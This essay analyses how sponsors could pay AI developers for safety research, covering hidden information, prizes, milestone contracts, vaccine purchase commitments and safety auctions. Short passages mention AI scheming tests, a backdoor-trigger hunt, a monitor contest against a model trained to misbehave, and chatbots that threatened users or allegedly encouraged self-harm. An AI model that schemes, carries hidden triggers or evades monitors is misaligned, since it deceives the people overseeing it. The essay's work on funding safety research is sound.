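# Paying AI developers for safety research when only they know how their systems fail

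## What developers know, and why they do too little safety research unpaid

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail and how to make harmful failures rarer. Universities, non-profit groups and public institutes do some of it, but the firms that build the most capable models hold much of the evidence. A sponsor (a government, foundation or other body that pays for safety research) can pay outsiders to work with public information, or it can pay a developer (a firm that builds AI models) to do the research or disclose what it has already found. Paying the developer raises an old problem in economics, because the developer knows far more than the sponsor about what the research costs and whether it works.

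### What only the developer knows

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists the records that only companies can see: logs of how users interact with a model, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used in a model's later training, and scores from internal tests. A developer can tell from these records which failures turned up in testing, including those it patched before release. It can also best estimate how much staff time and computing power a fix would take, how much less useful the fix would make the model, and how likely it is to work. Only the team that tried a method would know if it succeeded on a small model but failed on a larger one.

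Developers have already done some of the research that a sponsor might pay for, but haven't published it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons why. Many safety techniques also make a model more capable, so publishing them gives rivals an advantage. Attackers can use a paper on defending a model to learn what they have to defeat. Sometimes nobody wants to make the effort to write up the work.

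A government may not know what to ask about systems that a developer runs only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators cannot compel anyone to supply facts about a system's computing power, capabilities and uses until they have shown that the law covers the system, but they need those facts to show that it does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that the regulator has to prove a breach, while trade-secret protection often blocks access to the model weights and training procedures that would supply the proof. A sponsor can therefore learn much of what it wants to know only if the developer is willing to share it.

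### Why the private return is too small

Developers have too little incentive to do safety research unpaid because part of the benefit goes to people who never deal with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that produces fake intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that does not appear in the company's accounts. A company has even less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

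Rivals take another part of the benefit. Suppose a method for catching deceptive behaviour costs $50 million to work out and would then save each of five developers $20 million in accidents, or $100 million in total. The developer that does the work pays $50 million to save $20 million, while the other four save the same amount by reading the published paper, so nobody starts. The problem is worse because the cost is the same whether the finding protects one product or a whole industry, and the developer must pay it years before saving anything.

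Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that frontier AI developers do too little safety research because the knowledge it produces leaks to competitors. Economists find that knowledge leaks more readily from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other kinds, and safety research is almost wholly intangible. The argument is strongest for exploratory work, such as designing systems that engineers could mathematically prove safe, and weaker for small improvements to methods already in use. Trout infers the shortfall from research and development in general and does not measure leakage between AI companies. He works for a company that insures AI products and argues for compulsory insurance, though he states that the company did not pay for the research.

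A formal model gives a sharper account of who underspends. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, n. Each firm bargains with the provider over an access fee, then decides how much further safety training to do for its own product, k. Last, the firms choose how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit sold is

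c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the penalty for errors that more training could remove. The exponent β sets how fast training removes them. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's training, which fits any one firm's business less well than the firm's own. Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation. They cost the provider nothing directly, so it gains from safety only because a safer model commands a higher fee.

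The competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, since each cuts its accident costs partly to win sales from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its training helps every firm but it pays the full cost and recovers only a share of the gain when it bargains over fees. In Tsoy's formulas, if subscription fees are flat, the provider has half the bargaining power, ρ is one half, and firms still do some training of their own, the provider does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for provider and firms together. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for the rest, but each bargains alone, after the provider has chosen its spending.

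As long as the firms do some safety training themselves, they cut back by as much as the provider adds, so the total doesn't change. If a sponsor subsidizes the provider in this case, the firms save money but their products are no safer. The subsidy raises the total only once the provider does more than the firms would have done on their own. Tsoy finds that below that point, subsidizing the firms works better.

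These results are theoretical and rest on restrictive assumptions. Tsoy assumes that the downstream firms are alike, that the language model drives none of them out of business, and that the penalty for skipping extra safety training is small. The main measure of welfare omits harm to consumers, and the model leaves out catastrophic risk altogether. It therefore shows how undersupply can arise with everyday errors whose costs the firms themselves bear, but gives no estimate for the disasters that worry many sponsors most.

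### What the companies have published

Counts of papers offer a rough check. Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and asked whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product would give a company reason to pursue each approach.

| Approach | Papers | Commercial reasons for and against |
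|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Mechanistic interpretability (reading a model's inner workings) | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may speed up model design, but could hasten regulation |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Prevents embarrassing failures and opens high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly ask for them, and a company that writes the tests can shape them |
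| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Remedies may limit what a product can do |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes systems dependable enough for critical tasks |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely to improve current or near-future products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law and lowers the risk of scandal |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Invites bad publicity, regulation and lawsuits |
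| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Useful as agents spread, but blame for a failure is hard to assign |

Control, an eleventh approach that tries to keep a model from doing damage even if its aims are bad, also had no papers. The review named model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as the work most likely to stall without outside money. A reader commenting on *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a post about the review on the forum LessWrong, reasonably asked why control was missing from that list.

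More than two thirds of the papers fall under the first three headings, where the commercial reasons for research are fairly good, which fits the theory. But this is weak evidence, because the count leaves out unpublished work, which according to the review is probably especially common in robustness, and gives trivial and important papers the same weight. The count is also dated. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, credited Anthropic with solid tests for scheming, the pursuit of hidden aims by a model. However, no company earned better than a D+ on preparation for existential risk. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and the experts have wide discretion over how to weigh the evidence.

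Strauss and colleagues made a later and broader count, covering generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They found 1,178 on safety and reliability, 383 of them from five companies and the rest from six American universities. The increase from 80 in the earlier count to 383 does not measure growth, because the later count adds Meta and Microsoft, covers more years and includes topics such as bias. Company research increasingly concentrates on training and testing before release, and only 4% of company papers deal with high-stakes problems that arise in use, such as those in medicine and finance, persuasion or misinformation. The share is only 6% for the universities, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. Outsiders lack the usage data, and Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies holding it have economic reasons to play down what it shows.

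### Safety work that customers and courts already reward

The case that developers do too little safety research is easy to overstate. Trout himself raises the main objection, which is that some of this research is profitable. Chatbots that present made-up claims as fact lose customers and keep businesses from using them for serious work. A firm that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so developers surely spend heavily on it without a sponsor. Training on human feedback also began as a safety technique, and it became central to commercial chatbots because it made them more helpful. Paying developers for this kind of research would mostly fund work they were going to do anyway.

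Reputation also helps when the public can see a failure and knows which developer is responsible. Microsoft, for example, was embarrassed when its Bing chatbot threatened users soon after launch. Reputation helps less with rare disasters, because customers cannot compare developers on accidents that have not happened, and one company's disaster would damage them all. Each developer can then rely on the others to be careful. This free-riding is not inevitable. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators built an unusually effective system for policing one another, although, as Trout stresses, a federal regulator backed it.

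The Future of Life Institute reports a rising number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. Such claims give developers a direct financial reason to study how their models respond to people in distress. But the threat of lawsuits can also discourage research into failures that nobody has noticed yet, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own experiments had shown the danger. Delaney and colleagues raise this worry about research on model organisms.

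Customers and courts therefore reward work on failures that are frequent, visible and traceable to one company. Other pressures discourage work on rare catastrophes. Trout cites press reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. Neither can establish how large the shortfall is. But according to the Future of Life Institute, four of the leading companies have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger line, and some cited what competitors might do. We would expect this from firms when caution loses them market share and mostly benefits others.

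### The terms of the bargain

A sponsor that wants to pay for the neglected research faces two problems. The first is hidden information, also called private information, which the developer has and the sponsor lacks. For example, a developer may know that its model failed a test on biological weapons before the last patch. The second is hidden action, which is effort or care that the sponsor cannot observe after the contract is signed. For example, a developer may take money for a month's search for failures and give the job to its least experienced staff.

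*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example of hidden action that carries over easily to a safety project. Idling costs the developer nothing and produces nothing. Moderate effort costs 1 and is equally likely to yield a minor result, worth 1 to the sponsor, or a major result, worth 7. Thorough effort costs 2 and raises the chance of a major result to five in six; otherwise the result is minor. The sponsor sees only the result. If it pays 3 for a major result and nothing for a minor one, the developer gains 0.5 on average from either moderate or thorough effort. It is usually assumed that the developer settles ties in the sponsor's favour, so it works thoroughly and the sponsor nets 3.5 on average.

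Suppose the sponsor also pays 1 for the minor result. The developer then nets 1 from moderate effort but only two thirds from thorough effort, so it works less hard, and the sponsor's net gain drops to 2. An unconditional grant would do even worse, because the developer would then gain most by doing nothing. These calculations assume that the sponsor knows every cost and probability. Dütting and colleagues warn that the best contract is sensitive to small errors in such figures, and in safety research it is the developer who has those figures.

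Any scheme must also meet the participation condition, which means the developer must expect to gain at least as much from joining as from staying out. For example, a developer will not assign ten engineers to a safety project for $5 million if they would earn it $8 million working on a product.

A scheme is incentive-compatible if the truthful answer is also the most profitable one. (Contract theorists also use the term when the effort the sponsor wants is the most profitable effort.) A sponsor that pays whatever the developer says a fix costs invites exaggeration, but the developer gains nothing by lying if the sponsor makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The drawback of a single price is information rent, the amount a developer earns above its true cost because the sponsor does not know that cost. If the sponsor offers $5 million because the fix might cost that much, and it really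 costs $2 million, the developer keeps $3 million.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) distinguishes two ways of narrowing the gap in knowledge. In screening, the less informed side designs terms that lead the other side to reveal what it knows. In signalling, the informed side volunteers something costly, such as a used-car dealer's warranty. A developer might similarly offer to repay the sponsor if its fix fails within a year.

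The sponsor must also decide when to pay. With push funding, the sponsor pays for inputs before results exist, such as through a grant that covers a developer's interpretability team for two years. With pull funding, the sponsor pays only when someone delivers a stated result, such as a method that detects hidden sabotage in code. A prize offers this payment to anyone who succeeds, while a milestone contract offers it to one named developer. If the research fails, the sponsor bears the loss under push funding and the developer bears it under pull funding. Pull funding also requires the developer to finance the research until it delivers the result.

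## Prizes and milestone contracts for safety results

The most detailed plan for paying developers by result is *Safe AI Made in the EU*, a 2024 policy brief by Rehse, Valet and Johannes Walter of ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, Germany. It proposes that the European Union reward safer generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The brief argues that EU law mostly bans dangerous uses or imposes liability for harm. EU funding goes to computing power, data and business adoption, and none of the schemes the brief reviews pays specifically for making AI safer.

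### How the ZEW programme would work

The EU would first announce that it intends to commit substantial money. A board of experts would advise it on a series of milestones, how to test for each, and how much to pay for reaching it. To reach a milestone, a developer would have to produce a model that is safe to a stated degree and still useful, since otherwise a model that refused every request would win. The brief's example of a safety measure is how often a model's statements are correct when the user asks for facts.

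Developers would then preregister, and only those that had done so could claim the next reward. Preregistration also gives the EU a group of firms to survey about the smallest reward they would accept, using a procedure meant to make honest answers pay. Once the EU had fixed the reward, developers could work in whatever way they liked. The first to pass the tests would receive the whole sum. Its rivals would get nothing for that milestone but could compete for the next, which would be harder and pay more. For example, the EU might pay €20 million for the first model that answers no more than 2% of a hidden set of factual questions wrongly, and €50 million for the first to get below half a percent. (The brief gives no figures of its own.)

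Rehse and Valet take the idea of a ladder of milestones from how developers finance large models. Investors put billions into language models because performance improved predictably as developers added data and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. Rehse and Valet hope that milestones will push developers to find an equally predictable path for safety. They offer no evidence that one exists, and if safety improves through occasional breakthroughs, a board of experts will find it hard to space the milestones sensibly.

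The brief leaves open whether the EU should admit only institutions based in the EU, and whether it should require entrants to open-source their models so that others can use the safety techniques. Rehse and Valet would add these conditions only if the incentives stayed the same, which seems unlikely. They say the EU has very few serious contenders in generative AI, so admitting only EU institutions would exclude most of the firms whose private information the sponsor wants. A developer that makes its money by selling access to its model would also lose far more by open-sourcing it than most milestones could pay. It would be cheaper to make winners publish their safety techniques but let them keep their models closed.

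Rehse and Valet call these payments milestone contracts, but they are prizes, because the EU would pay only the first developer to reach each milestone. A developer that reached it a week later would receive nothing for the money it had spent, although Rehse and Valet say that the contracts guarantee revenue to a developer that reaches a milestone. ZEW's *Safe Generative AI*, the press release for the brief, describes payments to "the developers whose models reach a milestone", which could mean everyone who qualifies.

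The EU does not appear to have taken up ZEW's plan. The European Commission has planned close to €700 million for GenAI4EU, an initiative to bring generative AI into strategic industries. A 2026 call under that initiative, *Challenge-Driven GenAI4EU Booster in Apply AI prioritised sectors*, has a name closer to ZEW's plan, but it aims to spread trustworthy generative AI in aerospace, pharmaceuticals and telecommunications, according to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database. Private sponsors have run safety contests, but on a much smaller scale.

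### One winner, several winners, purchases and bonuses

Small changes in what the sponsor promises can shift a lot of risk between the sponsor and the developers. Suppose three developers each consider a safety project that costs $8 million and has an even chance of working. The sponsor offers $30 million to the first that succeeds. All three will fail one time in eight, so the sponsor pays $26.25 million on average, and each developer can expect $8.75 million for its $8 million. At least two will still lose the $8 million they spent, and one of these may have developed a working method but finished second.

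If the sponsor instead pays $17 million to every developer that succeeds, its average bill hardly changes, at $25.5 million, and no developer has to worry about being beaten. But the bill could now range from zero to $51 million. The choice should depend on what the sponsor is buying. A single payment makes sense for knowledge that the winner will publish, because three papers on similar methods are worth little more than one. If developers are making their own products safer, the sponsor has good reason to pay all that succeed, because each protects a different set of users.

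A single large prize spares the sponsor from guessing at the intermediate steps, but developers may have to work for years without income. A series of prizes for successive milestones pays them sooner. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that it can also reduce wasted effort, because competing teams hide their early results and so repeat one another's work. Smaller prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, could be given on condition that the winners share what they found. The drawback is that developers may reach the early milestones with a method that cannot reach the last one.

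In a purchase commitment, the sponsor promises to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price once someone has made it and it has passed its tests. Delaney suggests one for devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. Large government orders helped the early computer chip industry. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) note in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* that the Apollo and Minuteman programmes used over 95% of the chips made in 1965, which gave manufacturers enough volume to improve their production. But those orders were for a product that already existed, so they provide little evidence about the effect of promising to buy a product before anyone has invented it.

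A sponsor can also combine a grant with a bonus for success. In the example above, a $4 million grant in advance and a $9 million bonus would cost the sponsor $8.5 million per developer on average, the same as a $17 million payment for success alone. A developer that failed would lose $4 million instead of $8 million, which matters to a small firm that cannot finance the whole project. But success would pay only $9 million more than failure, instead of $17 million more, so the developer would have less reason to work hard.

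| Arrangement | Who loses money if the research fails | Whether the result becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for the first to succeed | Every entrant, along with those that succeed too late | Only if the sponsor requires it; losers have reason to keep their work secret |
| Payment to all who qualify | Each developer that fails | Only if the sponsor requires it, though developers have less reason to hide early results |
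| Ladder of milestones | Developers, for what they have spent since their last payment | The sponsor can require publication at each step |
| Purchase commitment | The maker | Buyers get the product, and the maker normally keeps the know-how |
| Grant with a success bonus | The sponsor loses the grant and the developer loses the rest | The grant can require reports, including reports of failure |

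### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The precedent that Rehse and Valet rely on most is a purchase commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy such vaccines for poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, explain in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that they thought a promise was necessary because once a firm has built a vaccine factory, buyers can press the price down towards the cost of making each dose. Firms expect this, so they build too small a factory or none at all.

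Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each firm also received a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the 200 million doses that poor countries needed each year. A firm that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the total, could earn an extra $225 million. *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)*, a proposal for a similar scheme for tuberculosis drugs, gives the initial price as $7 a dose, twice the later one. At an extra $3.50 a dose, the firm would collect its $225 million over about 64 million doses, or slightly more than two years of supply.

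The designers tied the money to capacity because a subsidy on each dose would have let a single firm with a small factory eventually collect the whole fund. Building a larger factory would only have let the firm collect it sooner.

In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and they increased supply as Gavi asked for more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine. By 2018 nearly half of the target children in those countries had received all their doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives and, at the initial prices, cost $83 per year of healthy life. The price later fell to $2.90 and both firms kept supplying it, so at least one of them would probably have joined for less than $3.50. The designers had preferred to risk paying too much because far more lives would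 have been lost if the firms had refused.

The commitment's contribution to this success is much less clear. Vaccines against the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. Kremer and colleagues concede that nobody knows when manufacturers would have delivered them otherwise, or at what price. They therefore compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine. The comparison is informative, but a single pair of vaccines cannot separate the effect of the commitment from other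 differences between them. *Unjournal Evals*, which collects outside reviews of the paper, calls for further robustness checks on the paper's estimates.

Critics accept the effect on supply more readily than the effect on research. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, find that the scheme sped up vaccination but did little for research, as only one new vaccine appeared while it ran. That vaccine, PNEUMOSIL, came from the Serum Institute of India, which had also received substantial push funding. *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)* describes a market in which two manufacturers limited supply and held back price competition, leaving over 55 million children without access. Light (2005), in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, had already objected to the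 original plan, which would have promised companies revenue like that from a major drug in the West.

Nagar and colleagues see a larger effect on research in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 American programme that ordered $29.2 billion of COVID-19 vaccines before regulators approved them. But manufacturers expected huge demand in any case, and they built on decades of publicly funded science. Nagar and colleagues therefore recommend combining purchase commitments with research grants.

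### How a vaccine differs from a safety result

The pneumococcal scheme tested a promise to buy a nearly finished product. Much safety research resembles what Kremer and colleagues call a technologically distant target, such as a malaria vaccine when economists first proposed these commitments. Researchers working on a distant target know far more than the funder about their chances of success. Pull funding should be especially useful in this case, because the funder doesn't have to guess which project will work, but this is also where the pneumococcal scheme offers the least evidence.

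Vaccine doses are also easy to count, and a course of three protects one child. A method for detecting deception in a model has no natural quantity to buy, because it can protect any number of users once it is public. A purchase commitment therefore fits only those parts of AI safety that come as separate products or services, such as monitoring hardware. A vaccine also keeps working for years against the strains it covers, while developers replace their models every few months, so a sponsor may pay for a method that works on this year's model and fails on the next.

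Purchase commitments for vaccines can add a further safeguard by having the receiving countries pay part of the price. For vaccines that are still far from being developed, Kremer and colleagues regard these payments as a test of demand that keeps donors from wasting money on a vaccine that meets its specification but that nobody wants. A safety method has no such outside buyer, but a sponsor could get a rough equivalent by holding back part of the reward until the developer uses the method in its own products.

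Lastly, unlike a vaccine manufacturer, which does not make the disease, an AI developer builds the systems whose failures it would be paid to fix, and it may have fixed some of them already. It could claim a prize for unpublished work it had already finished, or withhold a new fix until a sponsor offered to pay for it. Paying for finished work is not necessarily a waste, because the sponsor still gets a method that the developer had kept secret. But the sponsor would be paying the price of new research when the developer had only disclosed old work.

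### Which safety problems have a finish line

A prize works best when the sponsor can specify exactly what it wants, does not know who is best placed to deliver it, and can easily check the result. The driving contests run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, met all three conditions. DARPA could easily see whether a driverless car had finished the course, and Cuéllar and colleagues note that academic researchers won.

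Delaney considers compute verification, which means checking what the chips in a data centre are doing without seeing the confidential work itself, the most promising area for safety prizes. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend prizes for two such problems. One is to tell from measurements such as power use whether a data centre is training models or only running them, even if the operator tries to disguise it. The other is to speed up cryptographic proofs of what a model did enough for practical use. ZPrize, an industry-funded competition, has already paid out over $4 million for faster proofs. According to IFP, average speeds rose between 2.3 and 11.3 times, depending on the category, and the organisers made all the entries public.

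IFP also suggests a larger contest that combines prizes with upfront funding. Each team would get a small computing cluster and a research budget, and the teams would sign mock agreements about what they could run. The organisers would reward any team that broke an agreement without getting caught, or that proved another team had broken one. This is a sensible way to test technology that people will have strong reasons to cheat, although IFP admits the contestants would be weaker opponents than a national intelligence service.

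A prize for control research could also have a clear winning criterion. Delaney imagines a contest to build a monitor that uses a weak model to catch harmful actions by a stronger model trained to misbehave. Entries would have to reach a minimum success rate within a limit on computing power. Developers had published nothing on control in the count that ended in July 2024, so a prize might have drawn out work they weren't sharing.

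Some interpretability problems are suitable for prizes. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find the hidden trigger they had planted in a model. Checking an answer was easy because they already knew the trigger. Nobody has an answer key for the flaws that arise by accident in a commercial model, which are the ones a sponsor would most like to find.

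The main objection to prizes is that much safety research has no clear endpoint. Alignment is the problem of making a model's aims match what its designers intend, and Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a solution in enough detail for a technical prize. If the criteria are poor, developers will meet them without solving the problem. Rehse and Valet give the example of a model that avoids a list of forbidden words but still produces harmful content using other words. A panel of experts could judge the entries instead, but entrants would then have reason to work on impressing the panel. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid once a diverse panel agrees that alignment is solved, but decides against relying on it, expecting most progress to come in small steps.

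Some of the most useful research also looks for problems that nobody has thought of yet, which a sponsor cannot describe in advance. And a team that finds that a promising method is useless on larger models will usually win nothing for reporting it. Both problems limit what prizes can do for the fields listed in the review of company papers as most likely to stall without outside money. Of these, only safety by design has an obvious endpoint, a mathematical proof that a system cannot do some stated thing, and even then someone has to choose the right thing to prove. For model organisms and multi-agent safety, sponsors will probably have to pay for studies whose results they can't foresee, through grants or a mixture of grants and bonuses.

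Delaney adds that paying late is attractive because a philanthropist's money may more than double while the research goes on. One reader replied that the philanthropist gains nothing from this if the researchers could have earned the same return, because they would then value a prize of £2 million next year no more than £1 million today.

### Rewarding developers for moving to safer research

IFP's main proposal is broader than a prize. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to support ways of deliberately "pacing" the use of AI to automate AI research. IFP suggests that the government first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm, and set thresholds. The government would then give developers that crossed a threshold incentives to move staff and computing power to other work.

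IFP sets out the idea without giving a sum or a rule for earning it, and its word "incentivizing" could cover penalties as well as rewards. Its illustrative thresholds include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and misbehaviour by AI systems causing more than a set amount of harm. Crossing a threshold would only lead the government to consider acting. Fist, Khan and colleagues add in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

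Developers could also move their resources to work other than safety research, such as making society more resilient to AI, using their chips to serve more customers, or developing new applications. Many would find the commercial options more profitable, so the government might slow the risky research but still get very little safety research for its money.

More concretely, IFP wants Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, sign contracts directly with developers, for example to subsidize computing power for their alignment teams or to help them adopt better monitoring. This push funding could start before anyone crosses a threshold. The recommended budget for the whole center, at least $84 million a year, would limit how much it could buy. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomed the report and compared AI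 development to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake. He co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that might receive such contracts.

If the government pays developers to move resources to safety research, it has to know how they then use those resources. Because safety work and product work overlap, a developer could relabel some of what it already does and collect the reward. One of the mock agreements IFP lists for its verification contest raises the same problem. It would permit a common form of training only if the purpose was to make a model better aligned, and IFP warns that this may be impossible to verify even in principle. A government could probably confirm that a developer's chips had stopped running a risky experiment, but it would find it much harder to confirm that they were now being used for safety research.

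## How the size of the reward decides who takes part

A sponsor has to set a prize without knowing what the research would cost each developer. If the sum is too small, only developers with unusually low costs will compete, and perhaps none will. If it is too large, the winner keeps much of it as profit.

### An illustration with three developers

The following example uses invented numbers. Three developers could each reach a safety milestone, and any that tries is sure to succeed. Each knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 million. The sponsor and the other developers know only this range. The first to reach the milestone wins the whole prize, and all entrants are equally likely to be first.

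A developer enters if the prize multiplied by its chance of being first covers its cost. Its chance depends on how many rivals enter. Let q be the probability that any one developer does. With probability (1 − q)² both rivals stay out, and the developer is certain to win. With probability 2q(1 − q) it faces one rival and wins half the time, and with probability q² it faces two and wins a third of the time. Overall, its chance of being first is

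1 − q + q²/3

Developers with low costs enter and those with high costs stay out. Because every cost in the range is equally likely, the dividing line in millions of dollars is 100q. A developer exactly on the line breaks even, so for a prize of P million dollars

P × (1 − q + q²/3) = 100q

For a $100 million prize, this simplifies to q² − 6q + 3 = 0, which gives an entry rate of q = 3 − √6, or about 55%. The same steps give the other entry rates.

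| Prize | Chance that a given developer enters | Chance that at least one enters | Sponsor's average bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 35% | 72% | $36 million |
| $100 million | 55% | 91% | $91 million |
| $200 million | 81% | 99% | $199 million |

Doubling the prize brings diminishing returns. Raising it from $50 million to $100 million makes success 19 percentage points more likely and adds $55 million to the sponsor's average payment. Doubling it again adds only 8 points and another $108 million. The returns diminish because a larger prize attracts more rivals, which lowers each entrant's chance of being first from 69% at $50 million to 41% at $200 million. To be sure of attracting even a developer with a cost of $100 million, the sponsor would have to offer $300 million, because that developer would face two rivals and have a one-in-three chance of winning.

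The right prize also depends on what the milestone is worth to the sponsor. If it is worth $200 million, the $50 million prize leaves the sponsor $108 million ahead on average, compared with $91 million for the $100 million prize. If it is worth $2 billion, the $200 million prize is the best of the three, because missing the milestone would cost the sponsor far more than overpaying for it. The designers of the pneumococcal vaccine commitment reasoned similarly.

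Real safety research is less certain than this. If each entrant had a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, a given developer would compete for $100 million only 41% of the time, and the sponsor's chance of getting a result would fall from 91% to 49%. Doubt about whether the sponsor will pay has a similar effect.

### What the winner keeps

If a developer with a cost of $10 million wins the $100 million prize, it keeps $90 million. About $8 million of this makes up for the risk of losing, because with a 55% chance of being first, the developer needed a prize of about $18 million to break even. The other $82 million is information rent.

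A sponsor that knew every developer's cost could hire the cheapest, for $25 million on average, and would always get a result. A sponsor that doesn't know the costs and offers the $100 million prize pays $91 million on average and gets nothing one time in eleven. About half of what it pays covers research, including the work of developers that finish too late, and the rest is profit. Sponsors would therefore like to survey developers about their costs, if they could trust the answers.

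The rent is largest when a developer has already done the work. Its remaining cost is close to zero, it can submit on the first day, and nobody can beat it. The prize then pays for disclosure but no new research, and it may discourage research by others. Suppose the three developers in the example think there is an even chance that a fourth already has the answer. This halves their chances of winning, so the $100 million prize attracts no more of them than a $50 million prize otherwise would, and each enters only 35% of the time.

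Whether disclosure alone is worth the price depends on how much others would gain from it. In the earlier example, a method saves each of five developers $20 million. If one of them already has the method and publishes it, the other four save a total of $80 million. Publication is therefore worth $30 million to a sponsor, even though the payment causes no new research. If the sponsor paid $100 million, it would need to show that the public also gains. If the developer would have published three months later anyway, the payment only gives others the method three months sooner.

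The price should also depend on why the developer kept the work to itself. The reasons Delaney and colleagues give include the effort of writing up, which a small payment might overcome, and the loss of an advantage over rivals, which would harm the developer even though the research is finished. A sponsor could therefore invite developers to sell it finished work at modest prices before announcing a large prize for whatever is still missing. This would work only if developers did not expect the large prize. Otherwise they would wait for it.

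### Paying a bonus to the safer of two models

A prize for a fixed milestone gives developers no reason to go beyond it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving them one through an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or loses. This suits safety work because a developer cannot recover what it has spent on training.

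The regulator sets a minimum safety score for entering the market. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer, and this spending is its bid. The regulator tests the models, rejects those that score below the minimum and pairs the rest at random. The developer of the safer model in each pair receives a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The other developer may still sell its model.

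With a threshold alone, every developer that takes part spends exactly p, the cost of just passing. With the bonus, its most profitable bid is

b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where v is the value of the bonus to the developer and F(v) is the chance that a randomly chosen rival values it less. The term vF(v) is what the developer can expect from the bonus, and the integral is the part it keeps for itself. The integral is again an information rent, which exists because nobody else knows how much the developer values the bonus.

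One case in the paper can be put into dollars by setting the highest total value a model can have at $100 million. Suppose that passing the threshold costs $50 million, and that one developer values market access at $60 million and the bonus at $20 million. Under a plain threshold, it spends $50 million and nets $10 million. In the auction, it spends $55.5 million, wins the bonus 55% of the time and nets $15.5 million on average. The extra $5.5 million it spends on safety is half of its expected bonus of $11 million. A developer that values market access at only $46 million would stay out under the plain threshold, but the bonus makes it just worth joining.

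Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises participation by up to about 15% and bids by up to about 20% compared with a plain threshold. They calculated these results by assuming how developers' values are distributed and applying the formulas, though they call the results empirical. No company has bid in such an auction. The gain in participation disappears when passing the threshold is very cheap, because everyone joins anyway, or very expensive, because nobody does.

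In their one experiment with real AI systems, they trained image classifiers on sets of faces with different racial mixes and found that a more balanced set made error rates more equal. This supports their assumption that a developer has to spend more to get a better score, at least for one kind of fairness in small models. The experiment did not test how a developer would respond to a bonus.

The size of the bonus is a bigger difficulty. A developer never spends more on extra safety than the bonus is worth to it. The paper's examples include a $10,000 tax credit and a Google model that would earn $3 billion. A credit that small would change nothing. In the calculations behind the reported gains, the bonus makes up a quarter of a model's total value on average, or $1 billion for the Google model. Faster approval might be worth that much to a developer, but few regulators could pay it in cash.

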